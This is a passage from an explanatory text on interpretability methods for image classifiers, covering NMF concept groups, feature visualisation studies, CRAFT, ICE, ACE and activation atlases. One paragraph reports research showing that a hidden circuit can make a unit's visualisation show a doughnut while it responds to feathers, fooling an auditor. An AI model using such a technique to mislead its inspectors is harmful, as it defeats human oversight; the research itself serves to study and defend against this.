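Adding along the rows gives a score for each position, which makes a coarse heat map. The score of −0.2 at position 4 doesn't show that channel 2 raised the logit there while channel 3 lowered it. Olah and colleagues go beyond an ordinary heat map by computing each position's attribution to all 1,000 classes and compressing the results into one map. A reader can also point at a position to see how it relates to positions in other layers. GoogLeNet's max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small patch, which gave the raw gradients a checkerboard pattern, so Olah and colleagues shared the gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations.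 This made the maps easier to read, but they no longer show the network's exact derivatives.

Adding down the columns gives a score for each channel. With these scores, one can find that a floppy-ear detector raised the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle", an example from Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. But the scores leave out location. Half of channel 2's score of 1.2 comes from positions 1 and 2, where it is active with channel 1, and half from positions 3 and 4, where it is active with channel 3. The display partly compensates by showing a map of any channel the reader points at, but Olah and colleagues estimate that a person would need hours to go through all the channels with a slight effect.

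Keeping every cell separate loses nothing. That works for twelve cells but not for a full layer of GoogLeNet.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

In the small layer, channels 1 and 2 keep the same proportions at positions 1 and 2, and so do channels 2 and 3 at positions 3 and 4. Olah and colleagues observe that real channels and positions often work together in this way, while others do very little. They therefore use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to look for groups that combine positions and channels.

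The method starts by flattening the cube into a table *V* with one row per position and one column per channel. The user picks a number of groups, *r*. NMF then looks for two smaller tables, *W* with one column per group and *H* with one row per group, whose product comes as close as possible to *V*. It minimises the squared error

‖*V* − *WH*‖² = sum over all cells of (*V*ᵢⱼ − (*WH*)ᵢⱼ)²

on the condition that no entry of *W* or *H* is negative. Each row of *H* is a mixture of channels, and so a direction in the layer that feature visualisation can turn into a picture. The matching column of *W* says how strongly that mixture is present at each position, so it can serve as a map of the group.

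A common way to find the tables comes from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. It begins with a guess and applies two updates in turn, where *T* means that rows and columns change places:

*H*ₐⱼ ← *H*ₐⱼ × (*W*ᵀ*V*)ₐⱼ / (*W*ᵀ*WH*)ₐⱼ

*W*ᵢₐ ← *W*ᵢₐ × (*VH*ᵀ)ᵢₐ / (*WHH*ᵀ)ᵢₐ

The fraction compares the real table with the current reconstruction. It is above 1 where an entry should grow, below 1 where it should shrink, and exactly 1 everywhere once *WH* equals *V*. The updates only multiply by non-negative numbers, so no entry can become negative. Lee and Seung prove that the error never rises from one step to the next. But the updates aren't guaranteed to find the best answer, because the problem has many local optima, and a different starting guess can lead to different groups.

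For the small layer, two groups rebuild the table perfectly:

| | Channel mixture (row of *H*) | Strength at positions 1 to 4 (column of *W*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 0, 0 |
| Group B | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 1, 2 |

Position 4, for example, is 0 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (0, 2, 6). To see how an update works, suppose that *W* is already correct and every entry of *H* is 1. Then *W*ᵀ*V* has the rows (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 15), while every entry of *W*ᵀ*WH* is 5. Dividing the first by the second, entry by entry, gives the correct *H* in one step. Finding *H* usually takes many steps because *W* is unknown too.

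A group's attribution is the dot product of its mixture with the gradient, multiplied by its strength at each position and summed over all positions. For group A, the dot product is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2 and the strengths add up to 3, so it contributes 3.6. For group B, the dot product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the strengths also add up to 3, so it contributes −0.3. The two contributions add up to 3.3, the total for the layer. Channel 2's score of 1.2 is now split equally between the two groups, which the channel totals could not show.

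In a real layer, *WH* only approximates *V*, and the group scores miss any attribution that belongs to the remainder. NMF keeps the remainder small but ignores the gradient, so a small error in an influential channel can make the scores miss a lot of attribution. *FACE* tries to prevent this by adding a term to the factorisation that preserves the classifier's predictions.

### Choosing the groups

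The user chooses the number of groups. In Lucid, the code library behind the article's figures, the notebook for this technique uses six groups by default and five for a picture of flowers. More groups reduce the error but give the reader more to look at. With as many groups as channels, NMF can return the channels themselves, with no error.

Even with the number of groups fixed, the groups may not be unique. Take a table with two positions and two channels whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and a gradient of (1, −1). NMF can use the two positions as its groups, with contributions of 1 and −1, or the two channels, with contributions of 3 and −3. Both solutions rebuild the table perfectly, and in both the contributions add up to zero. The zeros in the larger example rule out such alternatives. The same may be true of a layer in which many detectors output zero, but a user can't assume it.

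The Lucid notebook runs the whole procedure on a picture of a dog and a cat at layer mixed4d. It orders the six groups from left to right by where in the picture each is strongest, and prints their contributions to two logits:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Labrador retriever" | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
| "tiger cat" | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

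The two leftmost groups favour the Labrador and count slightly against the cat, while the two rightmost do the opposite. The third group counts against both. A heat map could also have separated the two animals, but the groups add a picture of what the network detected in each region, using six items instead of hundreds.

Olah and colleagues chose NMF over less restricted methods because its groups seemed to them more independent and more meaningful, although less efficient at describing the activations. They report this from experience, without a comparison, but there are reasons to expect it. Lee and Seung point out that principal component analysis (PCA), the most common alternative, builds data from components that partly cancel each other, whereas NMF can only add parts. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that PCA may even reconstruct negative activations, which a ReLU layer can't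 produce.

NMF did badly in a test where the right answer was known. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built an artificial layer of 28 filters that respond to stripes and differ in three properties: the stripes' frequency, their angle and which side of an edge is dark. They applied several methods to the layer's activations and judged from visualisations whether each had recovered the properties. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered all three, PCA recovered two and NMF recovered none. Dey and colleagues suspect that NMF failed because it doesn't allow negative values. A switch from dark-light to light-dark is naturally a scale with two opposite ends, and an NMF group has only one end. They were looking for scales of this kind across a whole collection of activations,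 while the Labrador display uses NMF to find parts of one picture. The result therefore doesn't make the display useless, but it is evidence against the idea that NMF finds whatever directions a layer is organised around.

### Activations, gradients or attributions

Olah and colleagues suggest that the table to be factorised could contain activations, gradients or attributions. Groups of activations summarise what the network detected, groups of gradients summarise what would change its output, and groups of attributions summarise what produced the output it gave.

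These can differ a lot. In the small layer, the gradient is the same at all four positions, so a single group describes it completely. Increasing channel 1 or 2 at any position would raise the logit, and increasing channel 3 would lower it. This is true even at positions 1 and 2, where channel 3 is inactive and no grouping of activations would include it. The attributions at those two positions also leave out channel 3, because it contributed nothing there.

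Ordinary NMF does not allow negative inputs. The figure in the article by Olah and colleagues factorises activations, which are never negative after a ReLU, but gradients and attributions can be. Semi-NMF handles negative inputs by letting one of the two factors have negative entries. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses ordinary NMF for networks with ReLU outputs and semi-NMF for vision transformers, whose activations can be positive or negative. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF to language models.

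Factorising attributions seems to come closest to answering "why a Labrador?", but any faults in the attribution method carry over to the groups. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) decomposes attributions in image networks, using a sparse autoencoder instead of NMF. It warns that activation times gradient, the formula in the Labrador displays, is noisy when computed at a single point. It also combines the effects on all the logits into one target, because decomposing separate tables for every class would have been intractable.

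### Making layers fit together

Factorising mixed4d does not show how the network assembled that layer's groups from earlier detectors. Groups found by factorising an earlier layer separately may not correspond to the later ones. Olah and colleagues therefore try to make the earlier groups compatible with the later ones. They compute how much each earlier activation contributes to each later group, and divide the activation in proportion to the sizes of its contributions. An activation of 4 that contributes 3 to one later group and −1 to another becomes two entries, 3 and 1. They factorise this enlarged table and then merge the duplicated entries.

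The division ignores signs, so a detector that suppresses a later group counts as belonging to it as much as one that supports it. Olah and colleagues also fault the procedure for tending to create separate groups when one channel has different effects in different places. They say they are not confident in this definition of compatibility and expect something better to replace it.

### Doubts about the groups

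Users have to recompute the groups for every photograph, and the groups for one Labrador may not correspond to those for another. Users therefore can't use them to answer Kim and colleagues' question of how important ears are to a whole class. For this reason, later methods factorise the activations of many images together.

Another difficulty is that some units respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. This happens even in GoogLeNet, which Olah and colleagues chose partly because its units seemed unusually meaningful. They propose showing several varied pictures for such a unit, or choosing different directions as the dictionary's items. Grouping may help a little, because a cat-and-car channel that is active alongside channels for fur and whiskers is probably responding to a cat.

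Their other doubt is that attribution can depend on the path along which activations change. Suppose a logit equals the smaller of two activations, an ear detector's and a fur detector's, and both go from 0 to 1. If the ear detector rises first, the logit stays at 0 until the fur detector rises, so fur gets all the credit, and in the opposite order the ear gets it. Olah and colleagues suggest that a display could show how large this path-dependence is. They claim that attribution is steadier for high-level features than for the input, but several layers separate mixed4d from the logits, and the claim is based on their experience, not on measurements, so it remains a plausible conjecture.

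### Pictures instead of words

Olah and colleagues argue that a typical example is a better symbol for a group than a label such as "floppy ear". The example can be an image for a vision network, or a sound clip for a network that processes audio. One label would merge GoogLeNet's several floppy-ear detectors, and some familiar sights have no short name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn distinctions that people don't make, for which no language has words.

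The argument shows that a label can leave things out, but not that someone looking at a picture will notice them. A person who sees a swirl of brown fur and ears still has to decide what the unit responds to, probably in words, with no sign of which details matter. Researchers can at least check a written label against photographs. They can also check pictures by testing whether people who have seen them can predict what a unit will respond to.

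### How much the pictures tell people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the reference images were synthetic ones made by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (chance is 50 per cent). They were right 92 per cent of the time, and answered faster, when the reference images were photographs that activate the channel strongly. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on channels picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones.

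These scores are for generous conditions, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating images beside each question. With one strongly activating image and no others, the scores fell to 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs. The semantic dictionary also puts one picture next to each channel, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to what its readers learn. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points to a flaw in trials that include weakly activating images. If these all show corn, for example, a participant can reject the photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

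Photographs may have had an advantage too, because they show whatever tends to appear alongside the feature. If a beak detector's photographs all contain grass, a participant can pick the right new photograph by looking for grass instead of a beak. The test measures prediction on ordinary photographs, where such cues help.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks and found none easier to interpret than the older GoogLeNet. They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of activation. With synthetic images, people's accuracy dropped close to chance, so an image of what activates a unit most seems to be little help in predicting what else activates it fairly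 strongly.

### Whether the pictures are true of the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a unit's feature visualisation can be entirely unrelated to what the unit normally responds to. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet, with a classifier trained to distinguish photographs from the synthetic images produced by feature visualisation. The circuit passes on the signal of a feather unit for photographs and that of a doughnut unit for synthetic images. The combined unit therefore responds to feathers in practice, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. With such circuits throughout the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Whoever built a model could therefore deceive an auditor who relied on visualisations.

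Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary GoogLeNet that, like the one in the Labrador example, nobody had tampered with. They visualised the class units in the last layer, whose meaning is known, and fed the resulting pictures back into the network. A good picture of a cat should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, however, the synthetic picture of a class produced activations about as different from those for photographs of that class as photographs of other classes did. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference is expected in the early layers, since a synthetic image has unusual colours and textures, but the mismatch extended to layers thought to represent parts of objects.

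Geirhos and colleagues also prove a theorem with the same logic as the one on complete attributions. Feature visualisation finds a unit's maximum, and at best its minimum too, but many functions share both. Suppose an input runs from 0 to 1. One unit stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.9 and then climbs to 1. Another rises to 0.95 by the time the input reaches 0.1 and then climbs slowly to 1. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, yet at 0.5 the first unit is at 0 and the second is above 0.95. The theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activation from its maximum and minimum is guaranteed to beat guessing the midpoint. This is again a worst case, and the 82 per cent in the GoogLeNet experiment shows that the pictures carry some information in practice. The researchers advise using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis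 about it, and looking at photographs as well.

The optimised image is extreme. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity. It finds the selectivity that neuroscientists would expect, but its image for the face area produces a predicted response about four times as strong as a portrait photograph does.

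Several groups have tried to make the pictures more like real photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until the activations it causes in selected layers are distributed like those for real photographs of the class, or for image patches that activate the unit, instead of maximising a unit's activation. For inner units, it weights the activations by LRP scores, so that grass around a bird's beak, for example, has less influence. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, recognised 21 per cent of standard visualisations as the class they were made for, compared with 99.9 per cent of the new ones. Participants in a 58-person study also described the new pictures more accurately. However, much of the gain comes from information in the reference photographs, and the weighting depends on the reliability of LRP.

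Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the choice between photographs and optimised images as a trade-off. Optimised images can be too strange for people to interpret. Photographs look natural, but if one keeps all those above a cut-off, many will only just exceed it, and a small change in the cut-off can replace a good part of the selection. They ask instead for the collection of images that stays closest to natural ones while reaching a chosen average activation. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of a natural image *x* and *s*(*x*) the unit's activation, the answer is

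*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) · exp(*β* *s*(*x*)) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With *β* at zero these are ordinary images, and as *β* grows, strongly activating ones become more likely. To draw such images for DINOv3, a recent vision network, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator trained on pictures. Olah and colleagues had deliberately avoided generators, so that everything in a picture would be there because it affected the unit. A convincing ear from a diffusion model may owe its droop to the unit or to the generator's knowledge of dogs, and the picture alone can't settle which.

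## A chain saw image: finding concepts shared by a whole class

The groups that NMF finds in one picture of a Labrador may not match those in another. Methods for explaining how a network recognizes a whole class, such as "chain saw", therefore pool the activations from many photographs before extracting concepts.

### Clustering pieces of photographs

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method of this kind, ACE (automated concept-based explanations). ACE takes about 50 photographs of one class and divides each into patches of similar colour three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges every patch to the network's input size, fills the space around it with a plain colour, and records the activations it produces in a late layer. K-means clustering then groups patches with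 similar activations, and ACE discards patches far from the centre of their cluster. Each remaining cluster is a concept, such as the wheels of police vans. ACE ranks the concepts by TCAV score, the share of the class's images whose logit for that class rises when their activations move slightly towards the concept.

In Inception v3, the lettering on police vans was important for the "police van" class, but the asphalt under them was not. For "basketball", players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them. Jerseys can be anywhere in a picture, so SpRAy, which compares heat maps cell by cell, would probably have missed this shortcut.

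Ghorbani and colleagues checked the ranking by editing 1,000 new photographs. The top five concepts alone recovered roughly 80 per cent of the network's accuracy, and removing them made it misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had got right. The researchers also scattered pieces of each class's top four concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras, the network recognised more than 80 per cent of these collages, so the arrangement of the parts hardly matters for such classes.

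ACE has several weaknesses. Each piece belongs to exactly one cluster, so a patch that shows both the blade and the engine of a chain saw has to count as one or the other. The plain colour around a piece can affect the activations. ACE also can't measure how much information it loses by discarding pieces.

### Factorising a whole class

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the clustering with NMF. Their method, ICE, applies NMF as Olah and colleagues did for the Labrador, but to a table with a row for every position in every photograph of a class. A layer with 7 by 7 positions contributes 49 rows per photograph. Once NMF has found the mixtures of channels, ICE keeps them fixed and computes only their strengths for a new photograph, so each concept is the same mixture in every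 photograph.

ICE can also run backwards. Multiplying the strengths by the mixtures gives approximate activations, and the remaining layers turn these into an approximate prediction, which a user can compare with the real one. In networks such as ResNet50, the layers after the last convolutional layer only average each channel over all positions and take a weighted sum. If *s*ₖ is the average strength of concept *k*, *h*ₖ its mixture of channels, *w* the class's weights and *b* a constant, then

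logit = *b* + *s*₁(*h*₁ · *w*) + *s*₂(*h*₂ · *w*) + … + contribution of the remainder

The importance of a concept, *h*ₖ · *w*, is therefore the same in every photograph. The remainder is whatever NMF failed to reproduce.

### From crops to concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) combines ACE's use of pieces of photographs with ICE's use of factorisation. One of its main examples is the class "chain saw" in ResNet50V2, an ImageNet classifier.

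CRAFT first collects the photographs that the network classifies as chain saws, including those it misclassifies, which choosing by the correct label would leave out. CRAFT then takes random rectangular crops and enlarges them to full size. Crops need no filler colour, and many modern networks have seen crops during training. The network processes each crop, and CRAFT averages every channel over the crop's positions to get one activation vector per crop. NMF then factorises the table of crops and channels into 25 concepts, each a fixed mixture of channels.

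To find out what a concept means, a user looks at the crops in which it is strongest. Fel and colleagues interpreted the six main chain saw concepts as two parts of the saw, the engine and the blade, and four other things: a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. They chose these names themselves and acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label and that users may see what they expect to see.

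Fel and colleagues justify the averaging by arguing that ICE treats grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as separate concepts. That claim seems doubtful, since ICE puts all positions into one table and a convolutional layer runs the same detectors everywhere. Averaging also has a drawback, because a crop that contains a blade and a trouser leg produces a blend of both, which NMF then has to separate.

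As a check, Fel and colleagues repeated the procedure on a network with random weights. The concepts for "chain saw" changed completely and mostly grouped crops by colour, so CRAFT does depend on what the network has learned. However, it might not find the same concepts twice, because NMF can have several solutions. They were reassured by the small variation across five runs, but they compared how fast the logit fell when they removed concepts, and different sets of concepts could produce similar curves.

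### Splitting a mixed concept

Near the output, a classifier represents all images of a class similarly, because its last layer has to separate the classes with a linear function. Things that earlier layers distinguish can therefore end up in a single concept. CRAFT tries to separate them by going back to an earlier layer. It takes the 10 per cent of crops in which the unclear concept is strongest, records their activations in that layer, and factorises those activations. If a chain saw concept seemed to mix gloves with handles, the second factorisation might separate them. Fel and colleagues illustrate this step with a concept from the class "parachute".

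Participants usually thought a crop fitted its sub-concept better than the parent concept. But the user still has to decide which concepts need splitting.

### Scoring concepts by variance

NMF finds what is common in the activations, whether or not the network uses it to recognise chain saws. CRAFT therefore varies the strengths of the concepts and records the effect on the logit. It multiplies each strength by its own random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuilds the activations and runs the remaining layers. The importance of concept *i* is its total Sobol index, a measure from the statistical field of sensitivity analysis:

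*S*ᵢ = (average variance of the logit when only mask *i* varies) / (variance of the logit when all masks vary)

The numerator is the variance that mask *i* causes when the other masks are held fixed, averaged over all settings of those masks.

Suppose that only two concepts matter, the blade and the vegetation, and that the logit is 3*b* + *v*, where their masks *b* and *v* are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each mask has a variance of 1/12, so varying *b* alone gives the logit a variance of 9/12, and varying *v* alone gives it 1/12. Dividing each by the total variance of 10/12 gives an index of 0.9 for the blade and 0.1 for the vegetation.

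Now suppose the network needs both the blade and the engine, so the logit is *b* × *e*. For a fixed *e*, varying *b* gives a variance of *e*²/12. The average of *e*² is 1/3, so the numerator is 1/36. The total variance is the average of (*be*)² minus the square of the average of *be*, or 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144. The blade's index is therefore (1/36)/(7/144) = 4/7, and the engine's is the same.

| Logit | First concept's index | Second concept's index | Sum |
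| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3*b* + *v* | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3*b* − *v* | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| *b* × *e* | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.14 |

In the last row the sum exceeds 1 because both concepts get full credit for their interaction. The index doesn't show whether a concept counts for or against the class, because variance has no sign. In the second row, vegetation counts against the class but has the same index as when it counts in favour. The index also exaggerates differences, since a concept with three times the effect of another gets nine times the score.

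Fel and colleagues introduced the Sobol index because the TCAV score depends on gradients, which they expect to become noisier further from the output. On 100,000 ImageNet photographs, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices lowered the logit faster than removing them in the order of their TCAV scores. This is fair evidence for the index, although the test favours it because both work by turning concepts down towards zero.

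### A heat map for each concept

The crops show what a concept is but not where it appears in a new photograph. To locate it, CRAFT computes how the concept's strength depends on the pixels. The strengths come from a search for the best non-negative fit, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. Instead, CRAFT differentiates equations that the strengths satisfy at the best fit.

Suppose there is only one concept, its mixture of two channels is (2, 1), and the activations are *a*₁ and *a*₂. The best-fitting strength is (2*a*₁ + *a*₂)/5, so raising *a*₁ by 1 raises the strength by 0.4. The network's ordinary backward pass then carries the derivatives from the activations back to the pixels. Any gradient method can use these derivatives, and Fel and colleagues used Grad-CAM for the chain saw pictures. Methods that cover parts of the image also work, because they only need to recompute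 the strengths.

The result is a separate heat map for each concept, such as the blade, the engine or the jeans. A photograph of an astronaut on the moon shows why this helps. ResNet50 classified it as a shovel, and an ordinary heat map showed only which regions were responsible. CRAFT's two most influential concepts were "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow. One map marked the ground and the other the astronaut's legs. The concepts give a much better hypothesis about the mistake than a highlighted region on the legs would, though it still needs a test, such as changing the trousers.

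The map shows where the concept is, but not how much it affects the answer. It can highlight a pair of jeans brightly even if jeans hardly affect the logit, so a user has to read it together with the importance score. The map also has the same faults as the method used to draw it.

### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) argued that all these methods solve two standard problems in turn. The first is dictionary learning, or finding a set of directions that can rebuild every activation vector in a table. K-means, PCA and NMF all minimise the same squared error but restrict the solution differently. Sparse autoencoders also fit this scheme.

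Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on ten ImageNet classes, using a late layer of each network. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Method | Restriction | Relative error | Share of strengths at zero | Instability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | Directions at right angles | 0.54 | 0 | 0.38 |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means (ACE) | One concept per vector | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

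Instability is how much the directions change when the method is run on a different subset of the data. PCA reconstructs the activations best, but it needs every concept to describe each vector, and its directions change most. K-means gives the shortest descriptions and the most stable directions but the worst reconstruction. NMF comes second on all three measures, and Fel and colleagues recommend it as a compromise.

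They also point out that PCA can miss a concept that hardly varies. If every photograph of a dog shows its head, the head explains none of the differences between the photographs.

The compromise still leaves a lot out. An error of 0.57 means the remainder is more than half as long as the activation vectors. The descriptions aren't very short either. The figure of 0.95 for K-means implies 20 concepts, so NMF used about 11 of the 20 for an average vector in ResNet50 and about 6 in EfficientNetV2, another classifier.

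Zhang and colleagues measured the same trade-off by its effect on the model's predictions and on how well people could recognise the concepts. With 30 or more concepts per class, replacing the real activations with reconstructed ones reduced accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent for both NMF and PCA. They also asked people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, participants were right 74.4 per cent of the time with NMF, 66.3 per cent with clusters and 37.8 per cent with PCA (chance is 20 per cent). The difference between NMF and clusters was not statistically significant. PCA therefore gave the least readable concepts, although it reconstructed the activations most accurately. But participants saw concepts from sets of ten, so these results don't show that a set large enough to preserve the predictions would be equally readable.

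### Attribution again, with concepts in place of pixels

The second standard problem in the scheme is attribution, which is needed because a concept such as grass may help describe photographs of St Bernards even if it does not affect which breed the network predicts. Fel and colleagues treat the concept strengths as inputs and the remaining layers as the model. The TCAV score is then based on the gradient with respect to a concept's strength, and CRAFT's Sobol index is another attribution method. Fel and colleagues adapted seven more, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

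These methods also have the known problems with gradients and baselines. If several ReLU layers remain, the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to concept strengths as it does to other hidden features.

Having few concepts makes direct testing easier. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, while CRAFT has 25 concepts. Removing each concept in turn takes 25 runs of the remaining layers, and removing every pair takes another 300. The edited activations may still be unnatural.

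The problem is much simpler when the remaining layers are linear, because a concept's contribution is then its strength times its weight, *s*ₖ(*h*ₖ · *w*). Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and removing the concept all give exactly this number. RISE, which averages the output over many random masks, gives the same ranking. Fel and colleagues prove that in the linear case these four methods are optimal on three tests of faithfulness that remove or add concepts.

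Other methods don't give each concept's contribution to the logit. The plain gradient gives only the weight, so it ranks a concept with a weight of 2 and a strength of 0.5, which contributes 1 to the logit, above one with a weight of 1 and a strength of 3, which contributes 3. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies under noise, gives zero for every concept because the gradient is constant.

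The proof is less impressive than the word "optimal" suggests, because removing a concept from a linear model changes the logit by exactly the product that these methods compute. The proof also assumes a fixed set of concepts, although another NMF solution could have different contributions.

CRAFT's recursion also makes attribution less reliable, because it splits a mixed concept by moving to an earlier layer, with more nonlinear layers between it and the output. Fel and colleagues found that faithfulness scores in ResNet50 improved towards the end of the network. A user may therefore have to choose between a clear concept with an uncertain importance score and a mixed concept with an exact one.

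### Completeness

None of this shows whether the concepts suffice to explain the model's predictions. The extent to which they do is called their completeness. (For attribution methods, completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output.) In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues trace the idea to Yeh and colleagues, who asked how well one could recover the predictions from the concept scores alone.

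Grobrügge and colleagues build on multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), a method by Vielhaben and colleagues. In MCD, a concept is a subspace spanned by several directions, so it can include variations that a single direction would miss. One additional subspace covers everything the concepts leave out. If only a linear layer follows, the contributions of all the subspaces add up exactly to the logit. MCD also divides the class's weights among the subspaces, and the concepts' share is their completeness. In one example it is 0.66, so about a third of the class's weight lies outside the concepts the user sees. Completeness is useful to know, but a high value alone proves little, because a single "concept" that contained the whole layer would be perfectly complete and explain nothing.

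### Cleaner segments and ready-made names

MCD's concepts were hard to tell apart, so in 2025 Grobrügge and colleagues introduced HU-MCD, a version meant to make them clearer. It cuts up the photographs with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects and parts. It then passes each segment's outline through the network being explained and discards activations that depend only on the hidden area, instead of surrounding the segment with filler colour.

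In a test with 41 people and five candidate concepts per question, participants matched a region highlighted by HU-MCD to the right concept 70 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for ACE and 31 per cent for MCD. The team also hid and revealed parts of 500 photographs in order of importance. Hiding them lowered accuracy faster with HU-MCD than with ACE or MCD, and revealing them raised it at least as fast as with MCD. HU-MCD also found human hands as a concept for "tailed frog", a possible shortcut. However, it can compute importance only for layers followed entirely by linear operations.

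In *ConEx*, Elisha and colleagues start from words instead. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o proposes visible attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever, and a second model outlines them in the photographs. ConEx keeps the attributes that appear in at least 15 per cent of the class's images and cover enough of the object to pass a threshold. To find each concept's direction, it takes the average activation of 100 segments with the attribute and subtracts the average for 100 segments without it. It then multiplies a map of where the concept is present by LRP's map of relevance to the class, so the result is bright only where both are high. Unlike CRAFT's maps, these maps show a concept's relevance as well as its location.

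Elisha and colleagues tested the combined maps against ordinary heat maps by deleting and restoring pixels. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 8.5 on deletion, where lower is better, compared with 9.5 for the best of eight heat-map methods and 12.7 for Grad-CAM. ConEx also did well on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, but the team supplied the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail as concepts for that test. ConEx can score concepts for networks based on vision transformers, but it can't draw maps for them.

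Its concepts have names, but GPT-4o chooses the concepts without using the classifier. It might never propose a source tag for "horse" or jeans for "chain saw", and the requirement to cover the object favours parts of the object over its surroundings. A faithful explanation has to include any spurious cue the classifier relies on, yet Elisha and colleagues count it as a strength that their maps exclude such cues. CRAFT and HU-MCD are better able to find them because they start from the network's activations.

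In a 58-person test based on the same matching task, participants chose the right concept 72 per cent of the time with ConEx, 58 per cent with ACE and 34 per cent with MCD. ACE scored only 43 per cent in the HU-MCD study, so the near-equal scores of ConEx and HU-MCD don't show that the two are equally clear. Neither study included CRAFT.

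## A grey whale and a baseball: mapping a million activations

A user of CRAFT has to choose a class, such as "chain saw", before seeing any concepts, which is little help to someone who doesn't know where a network goes wrong. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tried to give an overview of everything a layer of GoogLeNet detects. Their activation atlas arranges many activation vectors on a two-dimensional map and covers each region with a picture made by feature visualisation. Four of the five authors had worked on the Labrador displays, which each covered only one image.

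### Building an atlas

Carter and colleagues ran a million random photographs from the ImageNet training data through the network. They kept one activation vector from each photograph, taken at a random position in the chosen layer, avoiding the edges of the image. Such a vector can have 512 numbers, one for each channel, so they needed a way to lay the vectors out in two dimensions.

They mostly used UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which links each vector to its nearest neighbours, then moves dots around the plane so that linked dots end up close together and unlinked ones further apart. An older method, t-SNE, turns distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours and searches for a flat layout with similar probabilities. Both methods are designed to keep neighbours together, but they don't preserve the distances between remote groups, so the width of a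 gap on the map means little. No flat layout could preserve every distance, because 513 points can all be equally far from one another in 512 dimensions, but only three can on a plane. As a result, some neighbouring vectors end up apart on the map, and some dots that are close together represent vectors that aren't neighbours.

Carter and colleagues then drew a grid over the layout, averaged the activation vectors in each cell, and made a picture for each average. Feature visualisation usually looks for an image whose activation vector *h* has the largest dot product with the chosen vector *v*. For the atlas, they multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle *θ* between the two vectors:

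score = (*h* · *v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)ⁿ = (*h* · *v*) × cosⁿ *θ*

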